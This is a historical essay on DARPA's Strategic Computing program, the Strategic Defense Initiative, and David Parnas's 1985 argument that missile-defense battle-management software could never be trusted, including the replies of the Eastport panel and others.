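# DARPA's Strategic Computing program, the Strategic Defense Initiative and David Parnas's critique of missile-defense software

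## The two programs of 1983 and what each meant by battle management

Strategic Computing (SC) and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) were two American military research programs of the 1980s. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for long-range research, ran SC from 1983 to 1993 and spent about $1 billion on it. DARPA wanted computers that could see, understand speech and reason about military problems. SDI, which its opponents nicknamed "Star Wars", grew out of a speech that President Ronald Reagan gave in March 1983. It aimed to defend against nuclear missiles and cost about $30 billion in its first ten years.

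Both programs depended on software that nobody had yet written, and computer scientists argued about both. Many critics suspected SC was a hidden part of SDI. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from a panel that advised SDI's managers on computing because he believed nobody could write trustworthy software for a missile shield. Planners in both programs spoke of "battle management" but meant quite different things by it.

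### Strategic Computing

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, the program's founding document, is dated 28 October 1983. The agency proposed to create a broad base of "machine intelligence technology" and to demonstrate it on military problems. It criticized existing computers as rigid, giving the example of a radar that tracked aircraft automatically in a recent conflict. The other side, which had the same type of radar, sent its planes over the horizon in groups of four that suddenly split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. The remedy was logically simple, but nobody in the field could apply it. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and fly it out to the radars, which took several days even as a crash program.

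DARPA hoped to fix this rigidity mainly with expert systems, programs that apply rules of thumb collected from human specialists. Users could change the rules quickly when the enemy changed tactics, and the program could display the chain of rules behind its advice.

The agency drew SC as a stack of layers. The bottom layer, infrastructure, consisted of computer networks, research machines and services that would turn a researcher's chip design into a working chip. The second was microelectronics, in both silicon and gallium arsenide, which withstands radiation better. The third was new kinds of computer, many with numerous processors working at once. The fourth was the "intelligent" functions that would run on these computers, such as vision, speech, natural language and planning. The top layer was military applications. Each application was supposed to set requirements for the intelligent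 functions, which would then set requirements for the computers, and the computers for the chips.

Applications came to drive the plan after a quarrel within DARPA. According to Roland and Shiman (2002), whose history *Strategic Computing* was commissioned by DARPA, which later stopped funding it, Robert Kahn, the head of the agency's computing office, wanted to build up the lower layers and let uses emerge from them. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would pay only for recognizable military products. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox, rewrite the plan around applications. Roland and Shiman consider the two approaches incompatible and think the tension between them strained SC for much of its history. The applications were therefore partly real goals and partly a way of selling computer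 research, so they are an uncertain guide to what the researchers wanted.

Strategic Computing began with three military applications, roughly one for each service. The first was an autonomous land vehicle that could scout up to 50 kilometers cross-country at speeds of up to 60 kilometers an hour, planning its own route and avoiding obstacles. DARPA estimated that its navigation system would need about 6,500 rules and a speed of 7,000 rule applications a second. Expert systems of the day averaged 2,000 rules and managed 50 to 100 applications a second. The second was a "pilot's associate", which would monitor an aircraft's systems, take over routine chores and converse with the pilot by voice in a noisy cockpit. The third was a battle management system for the commander of a group of warships around an aircraft carrier. Its reasoning software was the largest of the three, at some 20,000 rules.

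DARPA asked for $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and expected to spend about $600 million over five years. Only $6 million of the first year's money and $27 million of the third year's was for applications. More than half was for the technology in the middle layers. Funding fell behind the plan. Roland and Shiman put actual spending in 1985 at $68.2 million, and the sum effectively available in 1986, after cuts across the federal budget, at $104 million. SC's funding peaked at $132 million in 1988.

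### The Strategic Defense Initiative

SDI began with a televised speech on 23 March 1983, *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security*. Reagan (1983) said that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, then asked whether Americans might instead rely on intercepting missiles before they landed. He called on scientists to find the means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He described no particular system and allowed that the task might not be finished before the end of the century. He ordered an effort to define a long-term research program.

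James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led more than fifty scientists and engineers in the technical study. The Department of Defense published an unclassified summary, *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, in April 1984. Fletcher's team concluded that new technologies justified a major research effort. It considered attacks ranging from fewer than 100 missiles to a simultaneous launch of more than 3,000, carrying over 30,000 warheads.

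On 24 April 1984 the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, chartered the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the program, with a director who reported directly to him. Much of what SDIO managed already existed. Two of its former directors, Abrahamson and Cooper (1993), recall in *What Did We Get For Our $30-Billion Investment in SDI/BMD?* that about $1.8 billion (in 1993 dollars) came from the armed services, DARPA and other agencies, along with the projects it funded. Only some $50 million of this paid for new work, mainly studies of whole systems and of battle management. The weapons and sensors had budgets before Reagan's speech, but these figures suggest that the means of making them work together had received much less attention.

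SDIO's planners envisioned a layered defense because a missile's flight has distinct phases, each of which gives the defense a different opportunity. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) sets out the timing of these phases. The group, the SDIO panel on computing for battle management from which Parnas had resigned, assumed at least one layer of defense for each of three phases.

The boost phase, while the rocket engines burn, lasts only minutes. The missile is then large, fragile and very bright to a heat sensor, and destroying it also destroys everything it carries, which the panel assumed to be about ten warheads. The software would have to recognize an attack from satellite data, estimate its size and likely targets, and divide the missiles among the weapons within reach. Few weapons would be within reach, because the panel assumed that an orbiting weapon had a range of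 about 2,000 kilometers, enough to cover some 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If every missile rose from one place, only about 2.5 percent of the orbiting weapons could fire at them during boost. A launch area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometers would raise the share to about 10 percent.

After the engines stop, a small carrier vehicle called the "bus" releases the warheads one by one, each on a slightly different path, and it may release decoys as well. Fletcher's team counted this as a separate phase. In the midcourse phase, warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The defense has more time in this phase than in any other, but it also faces the most objects. Department of Defense planners expected that a future missile might carry tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys. The software would have to continuously track every object that might be a warhead, pass each track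 from one sensor to the next as the objects moved, determine which were decoys, and assign interceptors to the rest.

The terminal phase begins when the objects re-enter the atmosphere, and it may last as little as 40 seconds. Air resistance separates light decoys from heavy warheads, which largely solves the problem of telling them apart, but almost no time remains to act. In those seconds the software would have to take over the midcourse tracks, find any warheads that the earlier layers had missed, and commit fast ground-based rockets against them. Missiles launched from submarines might have little or no midcourse phase, which is otherwise the defense's longest interval.

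Layers looked attractive because their effects multiply. If each of three layers lets through 10 percent of the warheads that reach it, the whole defense lets through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, which is 30 out of 30,000 warheads. Fletcher's team thought that three such layers would probably cost less than a single nearly perfect one. However, the multiplication holds only if a failure in one layer does not cause failures in the next, and the layers were to exchange data throughout the battle. For instance, an error in the midcourse layer's tracks would carry over to the terminal layer.

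The team expected the software to be harder to develop than the hardware. It estimated that the software would take around 10 million lines of code, which would have to operate "reliably, safely, and predictably".

### Two meanings of battle management

In Strategic Computing, battle management meant helping a commander and staff make a plan. The carrier system DARPA described would display the positions of friendly and enemy forces, list the enemy's possible intentions in order of likelihood, and generate possible courses of action. It would then simulate the result of each course and explain how they compared. After the commander chose one, the system would write up the operation plan, distribute it, and compare events with the simulation so that the staff could see when the plan needed changing.

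The best example of the results is FRESH, the Force Requirements Expert System, which the Navy installed at its Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii in June 1986. FRESH tracked the readiness of ships and helped the staff decide which ones to send on each assignment. Officers could question it in their usual terms through a language program with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. According to Roland and Shiman, by 1987 it did in 90 minutes work that usually took the fleet's staff 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely to monitor its ships. The comparison measures speed, not whether the assignments were better. Still, routine use by a headquarters is stronger evidence of usefulness than a demonstration arranged by a contractor. FRESH was only one of five expert systems planned for the headquarters. Work on the second began in August 1987, and on the other three in 1988.

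The Army's version was similar. Its AirLand Battle Management program, which DARPA added to SC after the first three applications, was meant to cut the time a corps staff needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours. The two hours was a target, not a result like the Navy's 90 minutes.

SDI's planners used "battle management" to mean something closer to a control system. The Department of Defense defined its tasks as monitoring the situation, keeping account of the defense's resources, allocating them, and reporting. The Eastport Study Group defined it as the coordination of sensors and weapons, which would have their own computers for aiming and signal processing. At the lowest level, the software would combine data from two sensors to locate an object. At the middle level, it would distinguish warheads from decoys and keep two weapons from firing at the same target while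 another was left alone. At a higher level, it would set priorities among midcourse targets so that no single region faced more warheads in the last seconds than its rockets could handle.

The first difference between the two meanings is who decides. In the fleet headquarters, an officer chose among options and could reject them all. In a missile defense, people would decide mostly in advance, by writing the rules of engagement, and then at the top of the chain of command, by releasing the weapons. The panel insisted that strategic forces needed human control, but said that a purely defensive force might need less of it than nuclear missiles do. It also pointed out that better sensors could give leaders more warning, and so more time to think. But no person would review each shot the software assigned, because with thousands of objects in flight, nobody could check the assignments one at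 a time.

The reason is speed, because an intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour from launch to impact and each layer of the defense has only part of that time. If someone had fired a missile as FRESH began one of its 90-minute tasks, the warheads would have landed about an hour before FRESH finished. Yet 90 minutes was a great improvement for the staff in Hawaii, who were used to waiting 15 hours. The Navy also tried out a sister system at sea, the Combat Action Team aboard the carrier Carl Vinson. It could not keep up with events in real time but was still useful to the crew, whereas a missile defense with that limitation would have been worthless.

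The two kinds of system also differ in how fully people can test them in peacetime. The fleet has ships to assign every day, so FRESH's users could check its advice against their own judgment, and if it failed they could go back to doing the work by hand. The Combat Action Team went through fleet exercises in May 1986 and then a six-month tour in the western Pacific. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon University sent the Navy a revised version twice a year. Such trials test the program on the work it was built to do, though they do not reproduce a war at sea.

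The Eastport Study Group wrote that a missile defense could never be tested at full scale short of a war, a point that Parnas also includes in his list of difficulties. The panel observed that the same is true of America's own nuclear missiles, yet planners have confidence in them because the missiles work independently of one another. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can apply that rate to a whole attack, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. Coordination among the parts of a defense undermines this reasoning. The panel compared a tightly coordinated defense to a computer's operating system, which may seem to work perfectly under a light load and then fail under a heavy one, when delays and faults combine in ways its programmers did not foresee.

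## What connected Strategic Computing to missile defense, and what did not

Many computer scientists who followed the two programs in 1984 and 1985 thought SC was a front for SDI. Some suspected the Pentagon of hiding part of the cost of missile defense in SC's budget. A weaker claim is that SC's computers would end up serving missile defense whatever DARPA intended. There is little evidence that SC was a front, but fairly good evidence that SDI drew on SC's work.

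### The critics' case

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) led the criticism. According to Roland and Shiman, CPSR began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion group at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, whose members were worried about nuclear war and the role of computers in nuclear weapons. It incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan's speech, and SDI then became its main concern for several years.

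CPSR's argument against SC started from the way DARPA had organized the program. If military applications set the requirements for all the research below them, members argued, nobody could use SC's money to design a chip or study reasoning without helping to build autonomous weapons. They also doubted that the land vehicle, which DARPA described as a scout, would remain one for long. They asked who would write its rules of engagement, and how it would recognize friendly troops or children in its path. They had some reason to ask, because DARPA, in the introduction to its plan, looked forward to autonomous vehicles capable of "complex, far-ranging reconnaissance and attack missions".

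SDI raised the same worry on a larger scale, because a machine might have to act in a nuclear crisis before anyone could stop it. Critics argued that nobody could write an error-free program for a layered defense, and that an error might start a nuclear war. The claim about war is the weakest part of this argument, because the software would fire interceptors rather than nuclear missiles, and an accidental firing would lead to war only through the other side's response.

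CPSR also distrusted artificial intelligence. Severo Ornstein, one of the critics, complained that the field had been "full of false promises and hype". But Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, promoted SC as a way to make artificial intelligence practical. He told Congress in June 1983 that existing supercomputers did numerical work that the armed services had little use for, whereas SC would build machines for symbolic reasoning. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether anyone should want intelligent weapons, and it would have arisen without SDI.

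In 1985 the two sides argued in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the main American computing society. Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published an assessment of SC in February, Cooper replied in March, and Ornstein, James Gawn and David Benson published rejoinders in August. Jonathan Jacky, who also wrote for CPSR's newsletter, published an article on SDI's software problems in *The Atlantic* in June. Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a list of his writings from those years, that the article also explained artificial intelligence to non-specialists. Readers who met both subjects in one article may naturally have thought of the two programs as one.

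### Names and dates

Cooper (not the Cooper who later ran SDIO) told Roland and Shiman in 1994 that he had named both SDI and Kahn's computing proposal in the same period, which would explain their similar names. DARPA at first called the proposal the Strategic Computing Initiative. "Initiative" was the usual Washington word for a program that asked Congress for new money. "Strategic" was more misleading, because in military usage it often refers to nuclear war. *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), by a Defense Science Board panel advising the Pentagon, noted that most of SC's applications were in tactical warfare, "as may not be evident from this title".

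DARPA announced SC to Congress three weeks after Reagan's speech, and this timing also looked suspicious. But Kahn had suggested a large computing program to Cooper in the fall of 1981, and he finished a written proposal in September 1982, six months before the speech. He titled it "A Defense Program in Supercomputation from Microelectronics to Artificial Intelligence for the 1990's" and estimated the program's cost at $648 million to $730 million over six years.

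Kahn's main argument was competition with Japan, whose government had just announced a program to build intelligent computers. The military uses he suggested included interpreting photographs, combining data from several sources, planning, robotics and a pilot's assistant. Roland and Shiman do not list missile defense among them.

The 1982 draft does not settle the matter, because a program can acquire a new purpose after it is proposed. Kahn's next version, completed in May 1983, differed in ways that would have interested a critic. It was titled "Strategic Computing and Survivability", named the Soviet Union instead of Japan as the rival, and proposed production lines for gallium arsenide chips, which would survive the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion better than silicon chips.

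Roland and Shiman attribute these changes to Cooper, who had been pressing Kahn for clear military uses since before Reagan's speech. The applications in the new draft were a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an autonomous underwater vehicle. The historians also think that Cooper and Kahn wrote a paper with the same title for talks they had given to industry in 1982. If so, even the name may be older than the speech, contrary to what Cooper remembered.

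Congress had reasons to fund SC that were unrelated to missile defense. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He compared the danger to computing with what had happened to the American car industry, and urged DARPA to spend well over the $50 million it was requesting. Cooper later admitted that he had used Japan "unabashedly" to sell the program, though he did not think the Japanese were ahead.

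### Missile defense in the planning documents

DARPA mentioned missile defense in the plan it published in October 1983. In a chapter on why the armed services needed more adaptable computers, it wrote that commanders worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace gave way to war, when the rules of engagement might change quickly. It gave defense against nuclear missiles as an extreme example. DARPA expected events to move so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automation would probably be necessary, even though the decisions would be very complex and hard to predict.

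This is the best documentary evidence that SC's planners had SDI in mind. But the passage is only two sentences long, and DARPA did not choose missile defense as one of the three applications for trying out the technology. Peter Denning, a former president of the computing society that published the 1985 exchange, had a plausible explanation for passages like this. He thought DARPA wanted to rebuild academic computer science and used "visions of new computer-based defensive systems" to win the Pentagon's support.

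Cooper and his superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, had meanwhile asked the Defense Science Board to study military uses for the new computers. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and Nobel laureate, chaired the panel. In December 1984 the panel listed the seven uses it thought most valuable, including missile defense. In a covering memorandum the next month, the board's chairman, Charles Fowler, wrote that DARPA had already adopted three of the uses and was "actively considering the other applications as well".

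By then DARPA had handed its missile-defense research to SDIO, so it is unclear what was left to consider in that case. The memorandum may have been carelessly written. Still, a critic who read it in 1985 could fairly have concluded that SC might take on missile defense.

The panel's appendix on missile defense describes the connection more precisely. It was written by William Perry, who later became secretary of defense, and Duane Adams, who had been deputy head of the DARPA office in charge of SC. Adams knew the program from the inside, though he had some reason to defend it. The panel attached a notice that the appendix did not necessarily represent its collective view.

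Perry and Adams expected that missile defense would not determine SC's direction. They thought that work already planned for other purposes, such as autonomous vehicles, would meet most of missile defense's computing needs. They also did not expect computing to determine whether a missile defense was feasible. That depended more on beam weapons, sensor accuracy, enemy countermeasures, and the cost and reliability of such a huge system.

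They expected the computing to be difficult. Hundreds of computers would have to work together, and the software connecting them would be "the China Wall of the software world", which with existing tools might take as long to build as the original. Because engineers could not fully test the system in place, they would have to rely on a very elaborate simulator. Many parts would have to run for ten years where nobody could reach them. When an attack came, the computers would have seconds to respond and only one chance. Roland and Shiman cite the appendix as a dissent from the view that nobody could write such software, but it reads more like a list of difficult conditions than an assurance that anyone could meet them.

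Perry and Adams were most skeptical about artificial intelligence, the part of SC that DARPA advertised most. They wrote that a working missile defense did "not appear to need machine intelligence" for its main tasks. Programmers understood tracking, weapon assignment and hit assessment well enough to use conventional methods. These would also run faster, which mattered because the defense would have so little time to respond.

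They saw several supporting roles for intelligent software. It might help leaders interpret a crisis before an attack, or find a good allocation of weapons when calculating the best one would take too long. It might apply rules of engagement that officials could revise as circumstances changed. It might also diagnose faults in satellites and distinguish warheads from decoys by observing a missile's bus as it released them.

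None of this contradicts DARPA's remark about relying on automation, because software can act automatically without being intelligent. If Perry and Adams were right, SDI had little use for SC's expert systems but much more for its fast parallel computers and radiation-resistant chips. SDIO's later choices fit this analysis rather well.

### DARPA's own missile-defense research

In 1983 the strongest connection between Strategic Computing and missile defense was DARPA, which ran the program and was also one of the main sponsors of missile defense research. SDI could easily have been placed there too. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, therefore had to answer questions about both subjects in public, and one of those appearances did lasting damage to Strategic Computing's reputation.

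On 25 April 1984, the day after Weinberger chartered SDIO, Cooper testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee with other officials. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire at a missile in its boost phase, and whether anyone could realistically reach the president in time for him to make an informed decision. Cooper dismissed this as hypothetical. When they persisted, he called Tsongas's argument spurious and suggested that Biden was turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden replied that he did not want SDI "in the hands of a man like you".

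The senators had asked a reasonable question about a phase of flight that lasts only minutes, and Cooper did not answer it. The question was about SDI, however, and affected SC mainly because Cooper spoke for both programs. According to Roland and Shiman, CPSR's members concluded from the exchange that Cooper should not be in charge of SC either.

Other official statements were unlikely to reassure them. Lloyd Schwartz, a Washington reporter, wrote in 1984 that Pentagon officials had told Congress that people and computers would become "collaborators in the control of complex weapon systems". He summarized their message as a prediction that future conflicts would be "wars by computer", won by the side with better technology. The officials were describing SC, in which people would keep a share of the control, but a reader could easily have mistaken this for a description of SDI.

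Cooper gave a different account of his views in 1994, when he told Roland and Shiman that he and DeLauer had opposed SDI. They had not believed it could work and had feared that it would take money from better programs. Cooper had also worried that such a large and political program would unbalance DARPA and attract unwelcome attention. The White House sensed the opposition within the Pentagon and gave SDI its own office.

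Cooper then moved about $300 million of missile-defense research from DARPA to SDIO. DARPA's Directed Energy Office lost most of its work in 1984 and disappeared from the agency's budget the following year. Cooper told Congress in 1984 that the transfer was one of "the most spectacular transitions of technology in DARPA history". The agency used "transition" to mean handing research over to a user. In 1994 he said he had "dumped" as many of the technologies as he could on SDI because he did not expect them to succeed in his lifetime.

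The later version sounds more candid but is not necessarily more reliable. By 1994 Cooper could say he had doubted SDI without harming himself, and the story made him look farsighted. The transfer is better evidence than his recollection of why he made it, although Weinberger's decision to create SDIO had limited his choices. Whatever his motives, Cooper moved missile defense out of the agency that ran SC, which would have been odd if SC was meant to conceal it.

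In the separation, Cooper also transferred the work on gallium arsenide chips to SDIO. DARPA had planned these chips as a foundation of SC's microelectronics. They were attractive more for their resistance to electromagnetic pulse, a central concern for weapons in space, than for their potential speed.

Cooper approved the transfer partly for financial reasons. The program had committed DARPA to an expensive joint venture with Rockwell International to build a large pilot production line, and the transfer relieved the agency of that cost. He later regretted the decision. The critics were right in this case that the programs shared technology, although DARPA dealt with the overlap by transferring the technology out of the agency.

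### Which way the money went

In its first years, SC lost money and projects to SDI. Roland and Shiman blame SC's shortfall in fiscal 1985, when it spent $68.2 million of a planned $95 million, largely on the transfer of gallium arsenide and other work to SDIO. These losses count against the idea that SC was hiding the cost of SDI, because in that case SC's budget should have paid for missile-defense work.

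They also give figures of $62.9 million and $72 million for the same year. The $68.2 million figure seems safest, because the amounts they list for industry ($32.4 million), universities ($27.8 million) and government laboratories ($8 million) add up to it. By any of these figures, SC fell more than $20 million short of its plan.

SC was also too small to hide much. Roland and Shiman calculate that SDI began with about $2 billion, made up of $1.6 billion of existing research and $400 million of new money. SC's 1985 spending equaled about 3 percent of that total. SDIO's former directors recalled only $50 million of new money.

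A sum of that size could still have hidden a good deal of computing research, so the comparison does not fully rule out the charge. The two historians, who saw more of DARPA's records than an outsider could but not all of them, judge that the relationship between the programs was never what the critics first feared.

SDI hurt SC's budget again in 1986. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, a law intended to eliminate the federal deficit, forced cuts across the government. Reagan exempted SDI, so the rest of the Defense Department had to absorb SDI's share of the cuts. The year's budget for SC's computer architecture program, which paid for the new parallel machines, fell from nearly $40 million in January to less than $25 million by August.

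Stephen Squires, who ran the architecture program, got SDI to cover some of the loss. SDIO's own computer architecture program was in trouble, and he offered to help with it in return for money. He called the arrangement "a $20 million seat on the board". SDIO provided $15.2 million in fiscal 1987, compared with the $20.7 million in SC's own architecture budget that January. Its contributions were to rise each year and total $209.2 million by 1992.

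Roland and Shiman write as if SDIO paid the whole amount, but their source is an SDIO directive of October 1986, so the figures show what SDIO offered or planned to pay. The evidence is firmer for one contract, under which IBM was to receive $7.8 million over three years, $5.8 million from SDIO and $2 million from DARPA. SDIO also funded prototype computers at Encore, Harris and Carnegie Mellon, along with software and performance tests that interested both agencies.

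These payments support the claim that SC's research was useful to missile defense, and they show that SDIO was willing to pay for it. They do not show that DARPA created SC for that purpose or used it to hide SDI's costs. SDIO added its own money to SC's projects more than three years after SC began, and Squires sought it because of budget cuts that nobody had foreseen in 1983. Even so, CPSR had been right that researchers could not control the use of their work. Someone who joined the architecture program in 1984 to build faster computers, wanting nothing to do with missile defense, might have found SDIO paying for the project three years later.

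## Parnas's resignation and his argument that the software could not be trusted

In *SDI*, Parnas (1988) recalls that SDIO asked him in May 1985 to join its panel on computing for battle management at $1,000 a day. Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, was an unlikely opponent of a weapons program because he had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had helped develop software for the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft. The panel had nine members, according to Charles Mohr's New York Times report, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). Parnas attended its first meeting, spent two weeks writing papers on the problems it would have to solve, and resigned on 28 June.

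Parnas sent his letter and eight short essays to Commander James Offutt, SDIO's deputy director for battle management. Offutt told Mohr it was "probably true" that existing programming techniques would not be reliable enough, but said SDIO had asked Parnas and the others to look for new ones. The journal American Scientist published all eight essays that autumn, and Communications of the ACM reprinted them in December.

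In his introduction to the essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) wrote that he did not object to weapons development in general and had nothing to add to the political debate. He criticized the software SDIO wanted. He did not mention Strategic Computing, although his fifth essay, on artificial intelligence, is relevant to it.

Parnas sometimes put his conclusion very strongly, as when he told the Los Angeles Times, "I don't believe anybody is going to build this thing" (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*). His essays better support the narrower claim he made to Mohr in an interview, that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it." Software is trustworthy in this sense if people have good grounds to rely on it before its first real use. A missile-defense program might happen to work and still not be trustworthy, because nobody could have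 known beforehand that it would.

### Why software needs testing and repair

Parnas's first essay explains why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Engineers can describe most traditional products with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. If a beam holds ten tonnes and eleven tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will hold ten and a half. Engineers can't make the same inference about a program, because changing one digit in the input may cause it to run instructions that nobody has tried.

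Computer hardware also has a huge number of possible states, but it consists largely of many copies of small circuits, which engineers can test completely. Programs have little of this repetition. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study that Congress had requested, estimates that testing every sum an eight-digit calculator can do, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

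Programmers can reduce the difficulty by dividing a program into small modules and by using logic in place of continuous mathematics. Parnas recommended both, but thought that people could not foresee all the ways the modules might interact. His former colleagues in the Eastport Study Group agreed that any program of useful complexity contains errors, but disagreed with him about how much this mattered.

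Both sides used the space shuttle as an example. Parnas recalled that an unlucky sequence of events in its computers had once prevented a launch. The Eastport Study Group replied that such errors became famous because they delayed launches, and that none had ever occurred in the critical code for ascent and descent. This shows that programmers can keep errors out of the most important parts of a system. But the shuttle's managers could postpone a flight when something looked wrong, an option the operators of a missile defense would not have during an attack.

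In the third essay Parnas argues that programmers cannot avoid errors but still produce much usable software through trial and error. Most programmers work out what the computer should do first, then what it should do next, and so on. This works for small programs but breaks down when outside events can arrive in any order. It becomes hopeless when several computers run at once, because there is no single sequence to follow. Programmers therefore spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it. Managers release it when the rate of new errors falls to a level they can accept, and users find more errors after that.

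Parnas believed that software, including military software, became reliable only through repairs made after it was in use. He had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam, and he wrote that helicopters took programmers out to Navy ships to make changes.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, disagreed. In July 1985 he drafted an unpublished reply, *Computing for SDI*. McCarthy wrote that no law of computer science limited the size of program that people could make reliable. His best example was the software AT&T used when it converted the telephone network to electronic switching. By his account, it was about as long as the 10 million lines expected for SDI and more complex, and it worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end.

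The Office of Technology Assessment drew a different lesson from the telephone network, which it said had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. Both accounts may be right, since a system can work on its first day and still need years of correction. A lost telephone connection is also less serious than a failure in missile defense, because the caller can dial again.

### What a missile defense would lack

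In the second essay Parnas lists six characteristics of SDI's software and explains why each would make it hard to trust.

The software would have to recognize targets and decoys whose behavior nobody could know for certain before the battle. Programmers have to make assumptions about a target to decide how to identify it, how often to measure its position and how to filter out noise. An enemy could invalidate those assumptions on the day of the attack.

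The defense would also have to keep working after the enemy had damaged an unpredictable part of it. Parnas knew of programs that kept working after some of their equipment failed, but only when their designers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought a missile defense would meet none of these conditions.

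Deadlines were a separate difficulty. Programmers who must guarantee that a computer will finish on time usually calculate the heaviest load in advance and schedule for it. But the heaviest load on a missile defense would depend on how many objects the enemy launched and how many of the defense's own computers survived.

The system's size made all these problems worse. The battle-management program would have to connect many kinds of sensors and weapons. Most of these would have large programs of their own, which different groups would keep changing after deployment.

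The two remaining characteristics ruled out the usual remedies for software errors, because nobody could test the system under realistic conditions or repair it during a war that might last only 30 minutes. By contrast, even a minor change to an aircraft's software led to extensive ground tests and then flights that closely imitated combat, and errors still appeared in battle.

SDIO's supporters answered mainly that simulation could test the system. Offutt was convinced that computers could imitate an attack well enough for realistic tests, and McCarthy proposed simulated environments harsher than the expected war. The Eastport Study Group, which had the most detailed plan, wanted several independently built simulators to check one another and "red teams" to devise attacks. It also wanted to feed simulated data to satellites already in orbit, so that the tests would include the real equipment.

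*Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supported SDI, correctly adds that a computer cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one and so must treat each as real. But Parnas was worried about what the simulation would leave out. The people who write the simulator and those who write the defense program both have to guess what decoys the enemy will use. If both make the same wrong guess, the program can pass every test and still fail in a war. Using independent teams makes this less likely, though they may all rely on the same intelligence reports.

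The history of Safeguard, an American missile defense of the 1970s, gives some support to both sides. Its developers tested it in the Pacific by firing one or two missiles at a time at a test version. During tests of the prototype, they found that they had designed the software to tolerate the wrong set of faults. Because they had planned for changes of this kind, they corrected the mistake in a few weeks by altering perhaps 10 percent of the code. Good design made the repair quick, but the developers needed the tests to find the mistake, and a missile war would be over long before they could make such a repair.

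SDIO also pointed out that the United States had deployed Minuteman nuclear missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship-defense system without testing either as a complete system. The Office of Technology Assessment thought Aegis was too different to serve as a model for the software for a full missile defense. The only missile-defense software Americans had experience writing was for systems that worked only in the terminal phase.

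### The Eastport proposal

The Eastport Study Group accepted that a full-scale test was impossible and tried to make one unnecessary. It reported in December 1985 that technology that could be developed "within the next several years" could produce adequate software. But it largely agreed with Parnas about the designs SDIO had already paid for. Contractors had arranged the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an addition that would cost less than 5 percent of the total. The panel judged these designs infeasible because they required software that was too sophisticated and that nobody could test adequately. It did not expect any breakthrough that would let programmers write 10 million lines without error.

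It proposed to divide the defense into "battle groups," each containing a few sensors and weapons within several hundred kilometers of one another. A group would track the missiles near it, choose its own targets and send only a summary to higher levels. Engineers could then test the groups one at a time. If each group worked and the groups were independent, the whole defense should work.

Weapons that chose their targets independently would waste some shots on missiles that others had already targeted. The panel's preliminary simulations suggested that, during the boost phase, they would need about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defense to destroy the same number of missiles. The panel thought simpler software was worth the extra shots, because a country can buy more weapons but cannot fix overly complex software by spending more money.

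This is a better reply than simulation alone because it changes the system Parnas had criticized instead of relying on better methods to build it. The Heritage Foundation later cited this reply in support of Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small orbiting interceptors, each carrying its own computer. The foundation accused SDI's critics of assuming that one central computer would run everything. The accusation is wrong about Parnas, who had described a network of computers, parts of which might be missing when the war began.

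The proposal had a gap in the midcourse phase, where the panel still wanted to coordinate the choice of targets across the whole defense. The panel admitted that engineers could not easily test this coordination directly and would have to rely on simulation.

A more serious difficulty is the assumption that the battle groups would fail independently. Suppose a defense has ten groups, each with a probability of 0.1 of failing in a war. The probability that all ten fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion, if the failures are independent, but it is one in ten if a single fault in shared software causes all the failures, because the groups then fail together.

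Testing groups one at a time could not distinguish these two cases, because each group would work nine times out of ten in both. Even a shared fault that disabled every group in only one war in a thousand would make total failure about ten million times as likely as it would be if the groups failed independently.

Battle groups that ran the same program could be expected to share its faults. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that a software error causes a failure whenever particular inputs arise, whereas machine parts wear out at random. A second copy of the program will therefore fail on the same inputs. The battle groups would also meet the same new decoys within minutes of one another.

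The panel had considered this and suggested that different companies supply the groups, with different hardware and software, so that one error would be unlikely to appear in all of them. It also discussed having several teams write the same program and letting their computers vote on the answer. It acknowledged that the case for this technique would be weaker if separate programmers tend to make the same mistakes, and called for research into whether they do. Separate teams would share any mistake in the description of the enemy's missiles from which they all worked.

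Parnas had rejected the assumption of independence in June, six months before the panel reported. In his second essay, he included independent failures among the conditions he said a missile defense would not meet. He was thinking of damage by an enemy, but the objection also applies to battle groups.

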